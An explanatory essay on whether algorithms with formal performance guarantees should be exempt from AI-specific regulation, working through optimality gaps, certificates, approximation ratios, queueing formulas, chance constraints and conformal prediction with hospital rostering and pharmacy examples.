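# Should algorithms with formal performance guarantees be exempt from AI-specific regulation?

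## The proposal to exempt proven methods, and the terms needed to judge it

Some algorithms come with a mathematical proof about their results. A scheduling program can return a timetable with a proof that it lies within 3% of the best timetable possible. A control program can come with a proof that it never sends two contradictory commands. Such a proof is a *formal guarantee* that, if stated conditions hold, the algorithm's output has a stated property, always or with a stated probability. Several legislatures have passed laws on artificial intelligence, and some define it so broadly that a decades-old scheduling method might count. One proposal is to exempt any algorithm with a formal guarantee from these laws. An *exemption* removes a system from a law's scope altogether.

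### A rota from a solver and a rota from a neural network

A hospital department with 30 physicians must decide each month who covers which duty. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) describes software that does this by optimization, and a cardiology department already uses it. Staff enter their rules through a web page. The software turns them into a *mixed-integer program*, consisting of yes-or-no variables (such as whether a given physician takes the night duty on the 14th), inequalities that rule out forbidden combinations, and a score that rises with each wish granted and falls with, say, each understaffed ward. A *solver*, general-purpose software for problems in this form, then searches for the highest-scoring rota. It tracks the best score found so far and a ceiling that no rota's score can exceed, and it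 stops once the two are within 3% of each other. The remaining difference is the *optimality gap*, the proven maximum by which the rota found can fall short of the best possible score. For the cardiology department, the whole computation took about two minutes a month.

Gaps vary considerably from problem to problem. *A branch-and-price approach for the nurse rostering problem with multiple units* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2023) reports a four-week rota for 40 nurses with a total penalty of 592 and a proof that no rota could go below 590.5, a gap of about 0.25%. In *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026), the largest gap at the time limit was 27.99%. Both bounds are proven, but a hospital learns much less from the looser one about how close its rota is to the best possible.

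A trained neural network could draw up the same kind of rota. In *Anesthesia Practice Shift Scheduling With a Generative Deep Learning Model*, Emeneker, Heape and colleagues (2025) worked with an anesthesia group in Reno that has 30 different daily shifts and 31 scheduling rules and goals. They trained a network on about a year of past schedules, some 7,400 assignments, without programming in any of the rules. The network guessed each assignment from the three weeks before it, and the training procedure adjusted its internal weights after every wrong guess. On 1,000 assignments held back from training, the finished network erred less than 5% of the time. The team judged that its schedules complied with 29 of the 31 rules, and it is still unknown why it failed to learn the other two. These results were measured on one practice's data and do not rule out a bad rota in the future.

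The case for regulating only the network is easy to understand. In the solver's model, a mandatory rest period between two night duties is an explicit inequality, which an inspector can read and which every rota that solves the model must satisfy. In the network, the same rule exists, if at all, as a pattern spread across the weights, and Emeneker and colleagues concede that the network will probably not learn a rule that has only one or two examples in the data. Theodorou (2025), in *Respect the Unstable, Scale and Constraints in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, argues more generally that ordinary training looks for settings that optimize an objective, whereas allocating resources in the real world also requires satisfying hard constraints. INFORMS (2025), the professional society for operations research (the field that builds such scheduling models), stresses that the field's methods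 often yield provably optimal solutions. Neither proposes a legal exemption. But if the reason for AI law is that nobody can say in advance what a trained system will do, that reason does not seem to apply to the solver.

### Three families, with blurred edges

Optimization, one of the three families of methods the proposal concerns, is the search for a best or near-best choice under constraints. It does not always come with a proof. In *A Comparative Study of SMT and MILP for the Nurse Rostering Problem*, Combrink, Do and colleagues (2025) note a shift in medical scheduling toward combining exact methods with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that find good answers faster but do not guarantee the best one.

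Another family of methods models random processes. A queueing model, for example, treats patients' arrivals at a blood-collection center as random and calculates how long the line will get with a given number of open counters. *Applying Queuing Theory and Mixed Integer Programming to Blood Center Nursing Schedules* uses such a model to set the minimum number of nurses a Chinese hospital needs in each period of the day, then uses an integer program to build a rota around those minimums. A queueing model supports statements about averages or probabilities, such as the share of patients who wait more than twenty minutes.

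Verified software is a program together with a proof that it meets its *specification*, the precise statement of what the algorithm should do. This family overlaps with optimization. Combrink and colleagues gave the same nurse-rostering problems to Gurobi, a commercial optimization solver, and Z3, a tool from the software-verification community. Each had an hour to find a rota that met every constraint or prove that none existed. Gurobi generally did better on tightly constrained problems and Z3 on looser ones. If a law exempted "optimization" and "formal verification" as separate categories, it would be hard to tell which one covered a rota from Z3.

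The harder boundary runs between specified and learned methods. With a specified method, people write down the rules and the objective, and the computer works out what follows, though they may still use data to estimate a quantity such as the arrival rate of patients. A *learned system* is one whose mapping from input to output was shaped by training on data. Training usually means choosing the weights θ that make the average error on past examples small:

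L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), s_i)

where x_i is one of n past inputs, s_i is the right answer for it, f_θ(x_i) is the network's answer and ℓ measures how wrong that answer is. This is itself an optimization problem. *NurseSchedRL* (2025) shows how close the two can come. It assigns nurses to patients by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error in a simulated ward, and its designers wrote skill matching, fatigue and continuity of care into the reward. A solver's objective could contain the very same items.

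Read literally, an exemption for "optimization algorithms" would cover most of machine learning, because training a model is also optimization. A solver optimizes this month's rota and reports a bound on how far that rota might be from the best one. Training optimizes the weights of a program that will produce rotas later, and it normally gives no such bound for any of them.

Some learned systems do have proofs, however. Theodorou favors networks in which each layer reproduces one step of a known optimization algorithm, partly because that structure could make certification possible. Researchers have also proved, for particular networks, that the output stays within limits over a whole range of inputs. Many working systems are hybrids. INFORMS describes machine-learning forecasts of demand that feed an optimization model, and machine learning that tunes a solver. These two uses affect a guarantee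 differently. Tuning changes how fast the solver closes the gap, but the bound it reports is still valid. A learned forecast is an input to the optimization, so the proof covers only the plan given that forecast, not the forecast's accuracy.

### What a guarantee looks like, and where it can fail

Nearly all of these guarantees have the form "if assumptions A hold, property P holds with probability at least 1 − δ", where δ (delta) is the permitted chance of failure. For the cardiology rota, A includes the assumption that the staff data are correct, P is "every mandatory rule holds and the score is within 3% of the best possible", and δ is zero. For a queue, A might be that patients arrive independently at a steady average rate, P that a patient waits less than twenty minutes, and δ one in twenty.

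*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal to equip AI systems with safety proofs, divides a guarantee into much the same parts. It calls for a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification *relative to* the world model. It accepts a proof that covers all inputs or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation. It also accepts an estimate that converges on such a limit only as computing power grows, which a regulator should not mistake for a proof.

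A flawless proof can still fail to reach the real world at four points: the assumptions, the inputs, the specification and the implementation.

An *assumption* is a condition about inputs, environment or hardware that a proof takes as given. Emeneker and colleagues object that optimal schedules rest on unrealistic assumptions, including that everything will happen as planned and that any member of staff can replace any other. The first objection is fair, but it applies to any rota fixed in advance, including the network's. The second does not apply to the model by Meier and colleagues, which records each physician's qualifications. Queueing models have a different weakness. If a new clinic opens next door and the arrival pattern changes, the old probability no longer applies. This is an example of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to build a system and the data it receives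 in use.

Incorrect input data can make a rota unfair even when the model suits the department perfectly. Suppose ten physicians with no absences share 30 night duties, and one of them works half time. The fairness formula of Meier and colleagues sets each person's target in proportion to employment rate times availability. The half-time physician should therefore get about 1.6 duties and everyone else about 3.2. If a secretary records the half-time physician as full time, all ten get a target of three. That physician's load nearly doubles, but the solver still correctly reports that the rota is within 3% of the best one for the data it received.

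Mistakes in a specification are harder to notice. *The ASP-based Nurse Scheduling System at the University of Yamanashi Hospital* (Nabeshima, Banbara and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in Japan in which the team spent about a year generating rotas every four weeks, showing them to a head nurse and rewriting the rules wherever she found something unacceptable. Much of what head nurses know about rotas emerged only when they saw one with problems. The team calls its model "inherently incomplete", and most of the negative feedback from nurses concerned the modeling, for example exhausting shift patterns that no rule prohibited. Even the hard rules can be relaxed. In 60% of the team's test problems, no rota satisfied all of them, and the software has an option to turn hard rules into penalties in such cases.

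The cardiology department is so short of staff that its planners had to mark every duty as optional. Its rotas from March to June left 13, 4, 18 and 26 duties unassigned, though each was within 3% of the best possible score. The proof is sound, but the department still had to find cover for 26 duties in June. The gaps came from a shortage of physicians, which the solver cannot fix, but anyone who takes "within 3% of optimal" to mean that the wards have cover has misread P.

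The implementation can also introduce errors, because the proof covers the mathematical problem and not the code that the hospital runs. In two other departments where Meier and colleagues tested their software, it generated around 400,000 variables and a million constraints from what staff had entered on screen. A bug in that translation would produce a valid bound for the wrong problem. People also change rotas by hand after the solver has finished, because someone falls ill or a head nurse dislikes a pairing, and both the German and the Japanese systems allow this. The solver's bound does not carry over to the edited rota.

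### What an exemption would remove

*AI-specific regulation* applies to a system because it counts as AI. Much other law, including discrimination, product safety and data protection law, applies whatever the technology. If a rota gives women a disproportionate share of night duties, the hospital faces the same discrimination claim whether a solver or a neural network produced the rota. Limits on working time also apply either way. One department in the study by Meier and colleagues keeps certain physicians off certain duties for health reasons, so its scheduling system handles health information, which data protection law covers with or without a proof of optimality. The sociologist Alondra Nelson, whom Custis, Walker and colleagues quote in a commentary on legal definitions of AI, sees using existing laws and standards as an immediate answer to the complaint that AI governance always lags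 behind. An exemption from AI-specific regulation leaves these other laws in force and removes only the requirements that the AI statute adds.

How much that is depends first on the statute's definition. A *technique-based definition* sets scope by the method used, such as machine learning, while a *use-based definition* sets it by what people use the output for. The Canadian government's definition of "automated decision system" is mostly use-based. It covers "any technology that either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision makers", and its examples range from rules-based systems to neural networks. Both rotas fall within it if a planner relies on them.

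The solver's status is less clear under other definitions. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which follows a 2019 OECD text, covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. A solver fits that description almost better than a network does, and Custis and colleagues call the Act technique-agnostic. But under the Act, AI systems also use automated analysis to abstract what they perceive into models, and in the cardiology department people supplied the model's rules. Under the OECD's 2023 revision, whether a system counts as AI depends on whether it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU's AI Act uses a similar criterion.

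Who would benefit from the exemption also depends on how the law defines AI. If the law covers only machine learning, the solver is already outside it, and the exemption would help only learned systems with formal guarantees. If the law covers systems according to their use, the exemption would help the solver too.

A legislator or compliance lead assessing such a claim therefore does best to start with the guarantee and write out A, P and δ in words a ward manager would understand. The second step is to identify what the proof leaves out by checking it against the assumptions, inputs, specification and implementation of the system in use. The third is to check the current law, since exempting a system that no AI law covers changes nothing. The last step is to choose a treatment, which may be a full exemption, no special treatment, or *partial credit*, where the regulator accepts the proof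 as evidence for one legal duty and the other duties still apply.

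## What an optimization guarantee promises

Like the hospital rota, every optimization problem has decisions, constraints and an *objective*, the number to make as small or as large as possible. Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, the release report of an open-source solver, write the most important class of such problems in this form:

minimize cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, where some entries of x must be whole numbers

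Here x lists the decisions, c lists the cost of one unit of each, and each row of A and b is one constraint. A *feasible solution* is any x that satisfies all the constraints, whatever its cost. Anyone can check feasibility by substituting x into the constraints. Optimality is harder to check, because an optimal solution must cost no more than any other feasible solution, and a monthly rota has far more of those than a computer could list.

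### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

Suppose a clinic hires x junior shifts at €200 and y senior shifts at €300. It needs at least four shifts in total and enough capacity for six complex cases. A junior shift can handle one such case and a senior shift three:

minimize 200x + 300y subject to x + y ≥ 4 and x + 3y ≥ 6, with x and y not negative

Three junior shifts and one senior shift meet both constraints and cost €900. We can prove that no feasible plan costs less by multiplying the first constraint by 150 and the second by 50, then adding them. The left side becomes 150(x + y) + 50(x + 3y) = 200x + 300y, which is the cost. The right side becomes 150 · 4 + 50 · 6 = 900. This proves, without checking each plan, that every feasible plan costs at least €900.

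The two multipliers are a *certificate of optimality*. In general, any non-negative multipliers λ with λᵀA ≤ cᵀ prove a lower bound on the cost of every feasible x ≥ 0:

cᵀx ≥ λᵀAx ≥ λᵀb

Linear-programming duality also guarantees that, if fractions are allowed and a best solution exists, some set of multipliers gives a bound equal to that solution's cost. A checker only has to confirm that no multiplier is negative (a negative one would reverse its inequality), that the weighted constraints add up to no more than the cost, and that the bound matches the solution's cost. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that this work grows only in proportion to the number of nonzero entries in A and the length of the numbers involved. The check is the same however the solver found the multipliers.

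### The optimality gap

This gets more complicated when decisions must be whole numbers. Suppose the clinic expects seven complex cases instead of six. The same multipliers now give a lower bound of €950, but the plan that achieves it uses 2.5 junior and 1.5 senior shifts. With whole shifts, the cheapest plan is two of each, which costs €1,000.

A mixed-integer solver closes that difference by *branch and bound*. It solves the problem with fractions allowed, picks a decision with a fractional value and splits the problem in two, here into y ≤ 1 and y ≥ 2. The cheapest plan with fractions still allowed costs €1,100 in one branch and €1,000 in the other. Every whole-number plan lies in one of these branches, so €1,000 is a lower bound on the cost of any whole-number plan. On real problems the solver may repeat this many thousands of times, discarding any branch whose bound is no better than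 the best solution found so far. It also adds *cutting planes*, extra inequalities that every whole-number solution satisfies but the current fractional one does not.

At any moment, then, the solver has a best solution with cost U and a proven lower bound L. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiFE*, give the usual formula for the optimality gap, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

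gap = (U − L) / U

Suppose a solver stops with a solution that costs 1,020 and a proven lower bound of 1,000. The optimum lies between those two numbers, so the solution costs at most 20 more than the optimum. Dividing 20 by the solution's cost gives a gap of 1.96%, while the excess relative to the optimum could be as much as 2%. The two measures differ little here, but they differ more when the bound is loose. A 50% gap, calculated the same way, means the solution could cost twice as much as the optimum.

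The gap is an upper bound on the error, and the actual error may be zero. A solver that had already found the clinic's two-and-two plan would still report a gap of 5% before branching, although no better plan exists. The percentage also depends on which costs the objective includes. Adding an unavoidable fixed cost of 10,000 to both figures in the 1,020 example shrinks the gap to 0.18%, although the difference between them is still 20. A standard that accepts solutions "within 2% of optimal" would have to specify the divisor and which costs to include, so it would be simpler to ask for U and L.

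### A ratio proved for every input

A gap is known only after the solver has worked on a particular problem, whereas an *approximation ratio* limits in advance how far an algorithm's answer can be from the best one on any input that meets the assumptions. The standard example is the traveling-salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. In its *metric* version, distances are the same in both directions and a detour through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. The problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none can.

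In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoly Serdyukov each found a fast algorithm for the traveling salesperson problem whose tour is never more than 50% longer than the shortest one. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Break Traveling Salesperson Record* (2020) calls it perhaps the most famous approximation algorithm in theoretical computer science. The proof of the 50% bound is short, and the bound holds even when the length of the shortest tour, written OPT, is unknown.

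The algorithm begins with a *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. The tree's length is at most OPT, because deleting one leg of the best tour leaves a network that still connects every city. Walking along every road of the tree twice and skipping cities already visited would already give a tour of length at most 2 · OPT, as Azarmehr and Behnezhad (2026) recall in *Metric TSP in Sublinear Time*.

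The improvement, which the lecture notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) also describe, is to double nothing and instead pair up the cities where an odd number of roads meet, using the shortest possible set of extra roads. There is always an even number of such cities. To bound the extra length, take the best tour and skip all the other cities. What remains is a loop no longer than OPT, and its legs, taken alternately, form two different pairings. The shorter of the two is at most OPT / 2. After the pairing, an even number of roads meets at every city, so a single walk can use each road exactly once and return to its start. Skipping repeated cities turns that walk into a tour:

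tour ≤ tree + pairing ≤ OPT + OPT / 2 = 3/2 · OPT

No one improved on 3/2 for the general metric problem until *A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (2020). *Maximum Entropy is a 10/7-Approximation Algorithm for the TSP* (Jin, Klein and Williamson, 2026) gives that paper's ratio as 1.5 − 10⁻³⁶, and *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*, an online record of such bounds, lists a later one of 1.5 − 2.18 · 10⁻³⁴. Improvement also has a limit, since guaranteeing a ratio of 123/122, about 0.8% above the optimum, is NP-hard.

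For a regulator, a ratio of 3/2 is weak evidence about any particular route, because a delivery firm's vans could drive 40% farther than necessary and still be within it. The algorithm may do much better in practice. The 2020 paper gives no example on which its method averages worse than 4/3, but nobody has proved that the method always does this well. A gap computed for today's route is usually far more informative.

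The ratio also depends on the metric assumption. Airfares violate it because a direct flight can cost more than two flights through a hub, so the skipping step can make the tour more expensive. *The Salesman's Improved Paths* (2016) notes that guaranteeing any constant ratio is NP-hard without the assumption. The property P also needs careful reading. Azarmehr and Behnezhad's new algorithm achieves a ratio slightly below 2 while reading only a small share of the distances in a large problem. But it returns only an estimate of the best tour's length, not a tour, and the estimate is correct within that ratio with probability at least 2/3.

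### Checking a result without trusting the solver

In *The Refutation Gap*, Pandey (2026) divides a claim of optimality into the solution, which anyone can inspect, and the claim that nothing better exists, which comes with nothing to inspect. In practice, accepting the second part often means trusting a large and complicated program. Hojny and colleagues add that virtually all mixed-integer solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, so there is no guarantee that accumulated rounding errors don't affect their results.

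Optimization solvers sometimes return wrong results. In *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach*, Ihalainen, Vandesande and colleagues (2025) ran an optimization program on 1,786 benchmark problems and had it write a machine-checkable proof of its results. The proofs showed that the commercial solver Gurobi had wrongly reported solutions as optimal nine times, on four problems, and that an earlier version of SCIP's exact mode had returned four wrong results. These errors were few, but without the proofs nobody could have told which results were false. Writing the proofs added a median of 10.7% to running time, and checking them typically took almost six times as long as solving the problem.

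SCIP 10, released in November 2025, can solve linear problems exactly and write a certificate showing how it derived the result. The file contains the problem in exact numbers, the solution with its bounds, and a derivation that uses only a few types of step, all of which the clinic with seven cases can illustrate. One type adds up weighted constraints, which gives the bound of €950. Another rounds, which raises the bound to €1,000 because whole shifts priced in hundreds can never cost €950. A third splits the problem into alternatives, such as y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 2, and keeps whatever holds in both. A separate program then checks each step, and one available checker has been formally proven correct.

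Certificates require extra computing time. Of 350 benchmark runs that at least one version of SCIP finished within two hours, the ordinary version finished 342 and the exact version 161, and the exact version was around ten times slower. The certificate also doesn't cover *presolving*, the stage in which the solver simplifies the problem before its main search. Size can be an obstacle too. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) tackles a mathematical problem for which a single certificate would exceed a terabyte. It splits the problem into 38 parts, whose certificates took 1,970 seconds of computing time to check, but the split itself has no certificate. The extra computing time was more modest in Pandey's own project, which certified 121 claims about the smallest possible circuits. Checking took about 1.9 times as long as solving, and no claim turned out to be wrong.

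Checkers can also have bugs. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build verified checkers for several types of solver and found defects in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3, the verification tool that Combrink and colleagues used for rostering. His remedy is to write two separate checkers for most certificate formats and to publish a list of everything a user still has to trust, which always includes the specification. *RPX* (2026) states the same limit for a newer practice, in which AI agents rewrite optimization models. It certifies how the rewritten model relates to the original, but someone still has to validate that the original matches what people asked for in plain language.

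An authority that wanted to rely on optimality claims could therefore ask for the certificate and run its own checker. One track of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, a contest for solvers of yes-or-no problems, already works this way. The authority's check would establish the bound for the model as written, with the data as entered.

### A perfect order for the wrong demand

A stock-ordering problem shows how much that last condition matters. A pharmacy must decide how many units of a product to order before it knows demand. Each unit short costs 4 and each unit left over costs 1. Ordering one more unit saves 4 if demand turns out higher than the order and wastes 1 if it does not. The pharmacy should keep adding units until the two effects balance:

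4 · (1 − F) = 1 · F, so F = 4/5

F is the probability that the order covers demand, so the best order covers demand 80% of the time. If the forecast is a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, that order is 100 + 0.84 · 20, or about 117 units. The expected cost of shortages and leftovers is then about 28.

Now suppose that true mean demand is 130, with the same spread. The order of 117 covers demand only about 25% of the time, and the expected cost rises to about 68. With a correct forecast the pharmacy would have ordered about 147 units and faced an expected cost of 28 again. The solver made no error: 117 is still the best order for a mean of 100, with a gap of zero. The proof took the forecast as an assumption, and the assumption was false. (The costs of 4 and 1 were also inputs, and an objective that undervalues a missing medicine can do harm even if the forecast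 is perfect.)

A user who monitors only the gap will never see this failure. The pharmacy can notice it only by comparing forecasts with sales or counting how often it runs out of stock.

### Learned parts in a proven system

Kulkarni, Brero and colleagues (2025) report in *Making a Case for Research Collaboration Between Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* that the need to blend data-driven and model-driven methods was a common theme in the applications their workshops examined. In a 2024 survey of INFORMS Fellows, reported in *Synergizing Artificial Intelligence and Operations Research* (Wiberg, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 24 respondents, or 60%, said AI was extensively or moderately integrated into their work. The survey was small and was not presented as representative, but an exemption for proven solvers would clearly have to address systems that combine them with learned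 components. How much of the proof still holds for such a system depends on what the learned component does.

If a neural network supplies the demand forecast, constraints on the decision itself still hold. If the storeroom fits 150 units, the solver will never order more, whatever the network predicts. Constraints on what happens afterwards, such as running out on at most one day in five, hold only if the forecast is good enough.

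The objective can also include a learned part. Theodorou describes planning systems that optimize over a limited period and use a *value function* to score the situation at the end of that period. In complex systems, he argues, this function has to be learned. The solver can still enforce every safety limit within the planning period, given its model of how the system behaves, but whether a plan counts as optimal depends on the learned score.

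The European Commission's exclusion for systems that improve mathematical optimization might cover a learned search rule that decides which variable to branch on. Zhang and colleagues had a large language model write such rules as short programs. They first ran a quick test comparing each rule's choices with those of *strong branching*, a slow but effective method that tries out each possible split before choosing one. They then tested the most promising rules on real problems. The best of them beat SCIP's standard rule on ordinary processors, and even some neural-network rules running on graphics processors. As with any tuning of a solver, the bounds stay valid, because every whole-number solution remains in one branch or the other whichever variable the rule picks.

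A bad rule can still make the guarantee much less useful. In *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, Cheng and Basu (2026) constructed problems on which a learned rule matches strong branching's scores almost perfectly but needs exponentially more work. At size n, strong branching examines at most 2n + 1 subproblems, while the learned rule examines at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 30, those bounds are 61 and more than two billion. These are worst cases, and Cheng and Basu do not dispute that learned rules often work well on ordinary problems. But on a problem like these, a solver with a two-minute limit would stop early and return a gap that is correct but possibly very wide. A buyer should therefore ask for a maximum gap in use and a fallback for when the solver exceeds it.

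A learned component threatens the proof only when it may discard solutions. A cutting plane is valid if it removes no whole-number solution. If a neural network generates cuts and nothing checks them, one of them may remove the best solution, and every bound after that can be false. *CASP* (2026) describes a safeguard for approximation algorithms that use learned components: the program prunes only where a certificate shows that the optimum survives. On one type of problem, the certificate applied to only 12 of 97 real networks. The program found the exact optimum on all 12 and pruned nothing on the rest. *CASP* also proves a minimum for how much the method will prune, but on all 600 synthetic test problems that bound was true and ruled nothing out.

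### Robust optimization and unrolled networks

*Robust optimization* weakens the assumption about the forecast. The user specifies a set U of possible conditions instead of a single forecast, and the solver looks for the decision x with the best worst case:

minimize over x the largest value of cost(x, u) for any u in U

Suppose the pharmacy assumes only that mean demand lies between 70 and 130. The robust order is about 123 units, and its expected cost is at most about 53 anywhere in that range, compared with 68 for the original order. If the forecast of 100 was right, the robust order raises the expected cost only from 28 to about 29.

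This guarantee is better, but it still holds only under an assumption, which is that the mean lies within the chosen set. At a mean of 150, outside the set, the expected cost is about 112. The guarantee also applies only to cost. At a mean of 130, the robust order covers demand only about 36% of the time. A pharmacy that wants 80% coverage for every mean up to 130 has to order 147 units, and its expected cost is then about 47 if the mean is 100. Someone has to choose the set and the property to guarantee, and an inspector can at least read both choices.

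Other researchers build constraints into the learned system itself. *Algorithm unrolling* is the name for the networks that Theodorou favors, whose layers mirror the steps of an optimization algorithm. A typical step is

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ − αₖ∇f(xₖ))

The network takes a step of size αₖ from the current solution xₖ in the direction that lowers the cost f fastest, and P then moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. An engineer or a fixed formula sets αₖ in a conventional algorithm, whereas an unrolled network learns it in training. If the last layer applies P exactly, every output satisfies the constraints, even when the input is unlike anything in the training data.

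That is a formal but limited guarantee for a learned system. The network stops after a fixed number of layers, and its output normally has no lower bound, so the user knows that the plan is permissible but not how good it is. For whole-number problems such as rotas, finding the nearest feasible point is itself an integer program, and solving it may cancel the gain in speed. Theodorou writes that unrolled networks have outperformed the algorithms they are based on and generalize well to similar problems, but his article is an opinion piece that cites such results without presenting new ones.

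A certificate could supply the missing bound. If a neural network produced the clinic's two-and-two plan along with the multipliers 150 and 50, a checker could use the multipliers to add up the constraints, round €950 up to €1,000 and confirm that no plan is cheaper. The check would require no information about the network. The guarantee would be as strong as a solver's, but it would cover only that plan, so the network's next output would need its own certificate.

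## What a probabilistic guarantee promises

A certificate of optimality always holds for the plan it covers. Other guarantees apply to a long run of cases and allow some to go wrong, so δ, the permitted chance of failure, is above zero. Anyone relying on such a guarantee needs to know how often it can fail and which cases are included in the average.

### A queue close to its capacity

A *stochastic process* is a quantity that changes over time partly at random, such as the number of patients in a waiting room. The simplest model of a waiting line has one server, say a nurse who draws blood. Patients arrive independently of one another at an average rate of λ (lambda) an hour, and the nurse can serve μ (mu) an hour on average. Service times also vary at random and follow an exponential distribution, with many short visits and a few long ones. If the nurse takes patients in order of arrival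 and λ is smaller than μ, then in the long run:

mean time in the system = 1 / (μ − λ)

share of patients who spend more than t hours = e^(−(μ − λ)t)

With a capacity of 10 patients an hour and 9 arrivals an hour, patients spend an average of 1 hour in the system, including the wait and the blood draw, and about 5% spend more than three hours. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 9.9 an hour, the average becomes 10 hours, and about 74% spend more than three. The formulas are exact in both cases. They no longer apply at 10 or more arrivals an hour, because the line never reaches a steady state.

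A hospital that promises a waiting time is therefore also promising something about arrivals, which it doesn't control and can only estimate. Suppose staff counted 900 arrivals over 100 hours. Given random variation alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8.4 to 9.6 an hour, so the mean time could range from 38 minutes to almost two and a half hours.

The formulas also assume that the line has run long enough to settle. A clinic that opens each morning with an empty waiting room and closes ten hours later would never get near the 10-hour mean, so the model overestimates its waits. The model can also underestimate waits, because if 15 patients an hour arrive during the morning rush, waits will be long even if the average for the day is only 7.

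### Limits kept with a stated probability

An optimization model can include a probability directly. A *chance constraint* requires a decision x to respect a limit with at least a stated probability:

P(g(x, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − ε

Here ξ (xi) stands for whatever the user cannot know in advance, g is positive when the decision breaks the limit, and ε (epsilon) is the highest acceptable probability of a violation.

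Suppose the pharmacy from the stock-ordering problem wants its order to cover demand on at least 95% of days. If demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, it must order 100 + 1.645 · 20, or about 133 units. If the standard deviation is actually 30, the same order covers demand on only 86% of days. Even when demand is normal, the pharmacy has to estimate the mean and standard deviation. If it estimates them from ten days of sales and treats the estimates as exact, it will run out on about 7.5% of days on average, not 5%. *Data-Driven Moment-Based Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2021) warns that with some data-driven methods, the true probability of a violation may exceed the stated bound, and users have no clear way to correct for it.

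The pharmacy can avoid assuming a normal distribution by relying on past observations alone. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019), an overview of the field, assumes only that a distribution exists and stays fixed, even if nobody knows what it is. The pharmacy could order as many units as it sold on the busiest of the last 19 days. If those days and tomorrow all come from the same distribution, each of the 20 is equally likely to be the busiest. The chance that tomorrow's demand exceeds the order is therefore at most one in 20.

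*On Learning for Ambiguous Chance Constrained Problems* (2024) instead guards against a whole set of distributions. This can be expensive. If the pharmacy trusts its mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20 but wants 95% coverage whatever the shape of the distribution, it has to order about 187 units instead of 133. If demand is changing over time, past sales come from different distributions than tomorrow's. *Data-Driven Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs in Nonstationary Environments* (2022) handles this by allowing each past observation to move within a chosen distance. As in robust optimization, the guarantee depends on making that choice well.

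### Conformal prediction

The argument about the busiest of 20 days also works for the errors of a prediction model. This is the idea behind *conformal prediction*, which adds a margin of error to the output of any model. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the most common version. A hospital that wants to predict how many days patients will stay could apply it as follows:

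1. The hospital trains a model on some of its past patients, by any method it likes.
2. It takes a *calibration set* of other past patients, say 99 of them, and computes a *score* for each. Here the score is the size of the model's error, |actual stay − predicted stay|.
3. It sorts the scores and picks the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, where 1 − α is the desired coverage and n is the number of calibration patients. For 90% that is 0.9 · 100, so it picks the 90th smallest score. Suppose this quantile, q, is 2.5 days.
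4. For each new patient, it reports the predicted stay plus or minus 2.5 days.

*Coverage* is the share of cases in which the range contains the true value. It is provably at least 90% if the 99 calibration patients and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which they could have appeared is equally probable. The new patient's score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90, in which case the actual stay lies within the range.

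This argument does not depend on how the model works. A bad model makes large errors, so q is large and the ranges are wide, but the coverage guarantee still holds. It also holds for a calibration set of 99 patients, not only as the amount of data grows without limit. For a classifier, the method returns a set of labels instead of a range, and the set contains the right label with the stated probability.

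"Provable bounds" therefore can't separate classical methods from learned ones. The anesthesia group in Reno could add a conformal step to its scheduling network with a few lines of code, and the network would then have a formal guarantee that needs fewer assumptions than the queueing formulas do. An exemption for any algorithm with a proven error rate would cover almost every prediction model whose owner added such a step.

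The guarantee can also be worthless. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that a procedure could have exactly 90% coverage by ignoring the data, returning every possible answer 90% of the time and returning nothing otherwise. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives a more realistic case. A test for a disease might return one correct label for 80% of patients, both labels for 10% and one wrong label for 10%. Another might return both labels for 90% and one wrong label for the rest. Both tests have 90% coverage, but the second never gives a doctor useful information.

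The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets, and a hospital has only one. If that set contains 99 patients, the long-run coverage of the hospital's ranges typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points, and about 6% of the time it is below 85%. With 999 patients, the typical difference is about one point. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a slightly higher target gives a guarantee for nearly all calibration sets, provided patients are independent draws from one distribution. A standard could require that guarantee, or at least disclosure of the calibration set's size.

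### What 90% on average can hide

Suppose a method covers 95% of cases in a group that makes up 80% of patients and 70% of cases among the other 20%. Overall coverage is

0.8 · 95% + 0.2 · 70% = 90%

The guarantee holds, but patients in the smaller group get a wrong range six times as often as patients in the larger group. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a more extreme example, where a doctor's predicted ranges contain the true value for 95% of patients overall but 0% of those under 25.

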